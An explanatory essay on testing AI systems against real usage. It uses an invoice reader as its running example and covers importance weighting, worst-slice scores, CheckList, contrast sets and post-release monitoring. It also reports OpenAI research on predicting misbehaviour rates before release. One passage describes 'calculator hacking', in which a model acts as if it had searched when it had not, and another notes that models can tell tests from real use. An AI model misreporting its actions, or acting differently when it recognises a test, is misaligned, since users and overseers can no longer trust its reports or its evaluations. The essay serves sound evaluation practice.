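Researchers have begun to build tests of language models and agents from usage logs too. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests to scientific agents, describes several. RealClawBench rebuilds the working environment for 281 tasks from real sessions between developers and agents, and the best of 14 models solves 65.8%. It includes a task only if somebody can write a program to check the result, which may leave out requests with no clear right answer. *K-Bench* keeps the requests as they come and relies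 on judges for scoring. WildBench took 1,024 tasks from over a million chat logs but chose challenging ones, so they don't represent ordinary use.

OpenAI has used logs of real ChatGPT conversations to predict how an unreleased model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies, then measured it again in real traffic after release. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measure.

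The method predicted exact rates for GPT-5.4 less well. Overall, it did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, partly because many rates barely changed. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

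Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The invoice company should likewise run its test documents through the same scanner and file conversion it will use every day.

Real inputs are also useful for testing language models because the models may behave differently if they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, and 5.4% of real conversations.

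### Score each slice

The reader's overall accuracy is 86.05% if it gets all the unsampled kinds of document wrong and 91.05% if it gets them all right. Testing 40 documents of the unsampled kinds would narrow this range, but testing another 10,000 typed invoices wouldn't. If the reader gets 20 of the 40 right, its true accuracy on those kinds is probably between 35% and 65%, which puts overall accuracy between about 87.8% and 89.3%.

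That calculation treats the other three scores as exact, which they aren't. If a share c of n independently sampled documents is correct, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the slice is

c ± 1.96 × √(c(1 − c) / n)

A random sample of 500 invoices will contain about 50 handwritten ones. If the reader gets 30 of those right, the interval runs from 46% to 74%. Narrowing it to five points either way takes about 370 handwritten invoices, which would require a random sample of 3,700. It is cheaper to collect extra handwritten invoices and correct for their larger share afterwards. (For very small samples, or scores close to 0% or 100%, the formula is unreliable and the tester should use an exact method.)

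The correction is called importance weighting. As before, p is the input distribution in real use, q is the one in the test, and t marks an answer as right (1) or wrong (0). With M test items, the estimate of expected performance in real use is

Ŝ = (1/M) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · t(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

An item that is twice as common in use as in the test counts double. Suppose the vendor's full test set has 1,000 invoices, mostly typed:

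| Kind | In the test | Correct | Weight | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 850 | 833 | 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71 | 588 |
| Scanned | 100 | 85 | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 | 212.5 |
| Handwritten | 50 | 30 | 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 | 60 |
| Kinds never sampled | 0 | – | 0.05 / 0 | – |

The plain average is 94.8%, and the weighted average is 86.05% (860.5 out of 1,000). But the weight for the last row involves dividing by zero, so the formula leaves those documents out, which has the same effect as counting them all as wrong. Some software rescales the weights to average 1, which gives 90.6% but assumes that the reader does as well on the missing kinds as on the rest. Neither weighted figure contains any information about phone photographs.

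Very large weights also make the estimate unreliable. If the test had only five handwritten invoices, each would have a weight of 20 and would move the overall estimate by two percentage points. The method also assumes that the test's handwritten invoices resemble the company's. If the vendor's staff wrote theirs neatly at a desk, weighting them won't show how well the system handles a plumber's messier ones.

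### Look at the worst slice

A model can score well on average and still do badly on one group of inputs. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to detect toxic online comments, and its average accuracy was 92.2%. They then took the comments that mention each of eight demographic groups and measured the share of toxic ones the model caught and the share of harmless ones it let through. The lowest of these 16 rates, called the worst-group score, was only 56.0%.

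Part of the 36-point gap comes from scoring toxic and harmless comments separately, because a model can reach a high average by doing well on the more common kind. Even so, people in the worst-served group would learn little from the 92.2% average about how well the model works for them. A training method that focused on the worst group raised that group's score to 70.0%.

Of the kinds of invoice tested, the reader does worst on handwritten ones. The company could send these and the untested kinds to a clerk. The reader would then handle 85% of the intake and get 94.2% of those invoices right, if the sorting works. Whether that is better than having it read every invoice and get 86% to 91% right depends on the cost of clerks and of mistakes.

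The worst of many slices can also score low by chance. Suppose a tester scores an invoice reader on 50 invoices from each of 20 suppliers, and the reader's true accuracy is 90% for every supplier. The lowest of the 20 scores will average about 82%. Before dropping the supplier with the lowest score, the tester should score the reader on a fresh batch of that supplier's invoices.

Even within a slice, some documents are easier than others. ADELE, a method published in 2025, predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly by rating the question's demands and comparing them with those the model has handled before. A similar tool for invoices could use features such as image resolution and the amount of handwriting, and pass doubtful documents to a clerk. Reynolds points out that the features have to vary from item to item. A model's benchmark score is the same for every request,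 so it can't be used to predict which request will fail.

To check such a tool, the company can take all the invoices with a predicted success rate of around 90% and see whether about 90% of the results are correct. If the company developed the tool without phone photographs, it will need to check the predictions for those separately.

### Vary features that should not matter

A random sample may contain few examples of a particular difficulty, so the tester should also create some. CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software testing, uses three types of test. For the invoice reader, they might look like this:

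- Minimum functionality: simple documents that the reader should certainly get right, such as an invoice with one item and one total.
- Invariance: a perturbation test. With a different logo, the total should stay the same.
- Directional expectation: a change with a known effect. If the tester adds an item for €50 and corrects the printed total, the reader's total should rise by €50.

Invariance and directional tests don't require the correct answer for the original document, so they are easy to run on thousands of real invoices. But a system that always misreads a total in the same way will pass an invariance test.

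In 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. The table shows the percentage of tests each program failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a place name should not change the result | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Adding an insult should not make the text more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |
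| "The food is not poor" is not negative | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is not negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |

Each row covers many sentences of the same type. Two research models in the study were right on more than 91% of the film-review sentences containing a negation in a standard test set, yet they failed many of these simple tests. The failure rates don't show how often customers would see a mistake, because nobody measured how common such sentences are in real use.

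CheckList helped people find bugs. In a two-hour experiment, six participants who had its list of abilities and sentence templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs in a model, against 2.2 for six who had neither. A five-hour session with Microsoft's team also turned up many bugs the team hadn't known about, although customers had been using the program for years.

Contrast sets do roughly the opposite of an invariance test. An expert makes small edits to a test example, and these usually change the right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) provides them for ten existing language data sets. The last column in the table counts a set only if the model got the original and every edited version right.

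| Task | Original | Edited | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does a sentence correctly describe two pictures? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

In the last task, the program has to work out that "with forks" belongs to "ate" in "We ate spaghetti with forks", while "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti" in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". If its results on the two versions were independent, it would get both right 0.647 × 0.460, or 30%, of the time. It did so only 17.3% of the time, so it must often have made the same choice for both versions, which guarantees one mistake. For the film reviews, the same multiplication gives 79%, close to the actual figure, so the column adds little to the two scores beside it.

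The researchers also tested themselves on four of the data sets, each answering only questions that someone else had edited. Their score on film reviews hardly changed, and their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a task where the model dropped 15.1. So the edited questions were not much harder for people, or at least for experts.

Most edits took one to three minutes each, and at that rate 1,000 edits would take 17 to 50 hours. For the invoice reader, an expert might swap the invoice date and the due date, or turn an invoice into a credit note. A failure on an edited example shows that the model has a fault, but Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that passing can't confirm it would handle every similar case.

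### Hold out whole sites and periods

If invoices from one supplier are in both the training and test sets, the invoice reader may do well because it was trained on that supplier's layout. To claim that it works on new suppliers, the tester has to keep every invoice from some suppliers out of training. A claim about a new branch requires keeping all of one branch's invoices out of training, and a claim about next year requires training on older invoices and testing on the most recent ones.

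In *WILDS*, a model that detects tumours in tissue slides got 93.2% right on new slides from the hospitals it was trained on and 70.3% on slides from another hospital. Harder slides at the other hospital may explain part of this gap. *WILDS* tested a similar explanation for photographs of wheat by adding some images from the new region to the training data. The model scored 63.3% on the same test images with this added data and 49.6% without it, so the test images were not simply too hard. The company could similarly test whether retraining on a new branch's invoices would help.

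These drops are larger than a tester should normally expect, because the researchers chose data sets with large drops. They left out others, including street scenes from different places and reviews by new Yelp users, because the drops on them were small.

Some problems can appear only when several changes occur together. On satellite images, the performance gap between regions appeared only when the test images came from later years than the training images. Testing a new branch and a later period separately could miss such a problem, so the company should also test recent invoices from the new branch.

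### Repeat the runs

Some systems give different answers to the same input. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests how well language models operate particle physics software. One model setup passed between 13 and 16 of the 28 tasks in each of five runs. If another setup passed 15 in a single run, that result wouldn't show which was better.

The company can run every invoice through the reader three times and send it to a clerk if the totals differ. The extra runs show how consistent the reader is, but they don't enlarge the sample. The confidence interval for three runs on 50 handwritten invoices should still be based on 50 invoices.

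### Rare but grave errors

A wrong date is a nuisance, while a wrong bank account number could send a payment to a stranger. Suppose the tester checks n independent invoices and finds no wrong account numbers. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3 / n

By the rule of three, a tester who finds no failures in 300 invoices can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a company with 50,000 invoices a year, that still allows for up to 500 misdirected payments. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the tester would have to check 300,000 invoices without finding a failure.

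The bound applies only to the distribution the invoices came from. A clean result on 300 typed invoices is not evidence of how the system handles handwritten ones. 300 invoices from one supplier, with the same account number in the same place, are closer to one independent case than to 300.

Even large logs can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in importance weighting. This works only if testers can recognize risky conversations and the logs contain some.

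A simpler option is to compare every account number with the one on file and phone the supplier if they differ. The company can then prevent most of the harm without knowing the exact failure rate. It should also report wrong account numbers separately from wrong dates.

### Keep measuring after release

Reynolds recommends starting with a shadow phase, in which the new system runs alongside the normal work without affecting it. For the invoice reader, clerks would keep entering everything, and the company would compare their entries with the reader's. After that, the company can check a random sample every month. Monitoring doesn't replace the earlier tests, because it finds mistakes only after they start to cost money.

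The mix of inputs may change once people trust the reader, since users decide what to give a system based on what they think it can do. Staff who used to type out handwritten invoices may start feeding them to the reader instead. If handwritten invoices rise from 10% to 25% of the intake and typed ones fall from 60% to 45%, overall accuracy falls to between 80.35% and 85.35%, even though the reader hasn't changed. Clerks may also check its output less carefully after months without a serious mistake.

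Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's data. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in use may not be the reason. Either way, a rate measured at launch can soon be out of date.

The company should test again when it starts using a new version of the reader, a new scanner or a new group of suppliers. It can keep its answer key and scoring rules, and after a change of scanner it may only have to retest the scanned invoices.

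A test can also stop working because developers train on it. If the company sends the vendor every invoice that the reader got wrong, the reader may well improve, so sending them is worthwhile. But its score on those invoices will rise even if it has only learned those particular documents. The company can avoid this problem by testing the reader on new invoices from each month's post and scoring the results before sharing the invoices. CheckList's templates are more vulnerable because a developer can easily generate thousands of sentences about planes that weren't awful and train on them.

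### What developers and deployers can each supply

Neither the vendor nor the company can do all of this alone. Reynolds divides the evidence between the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who puts it to use. For the invoice reader, the division would be roughly as follows:

| The vendor can supply | Only the company can supply |
|---|---|
| The exact version tested, and where its training data came from | Which kinds of invoice arrive, and how often |
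| Results for each test document, not just the average | Correct entries for a sample of its own invoices |
| Known failures, and which changes make old results invalid | How many of the reader's errors its clerks catch |
| Notice of updates, and a way to stay on the tested version | What happens after an error, and what it costs |

In return, the vendor needs to hear about failures, because it never sees most of the invoices its customers receive.

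When a chatbot runs on its developer's own website, only the developer has the usage logs. Outsiders can use public collections such as WildChat, which consists of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers agreed to share. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict misbehaviour rates, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI data. The WildChat predictions are accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

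Privacy limits what even the developer can use. OpenAI's sample covered only people who allow the company to use their conversations to improve its models, and its software first removed names and other identifying details. The sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attached files, and most people would give a chatbot an invoice as an attachment. A company that builds an invoice reader on one of these models would still have to test it on the invoices the company receives.
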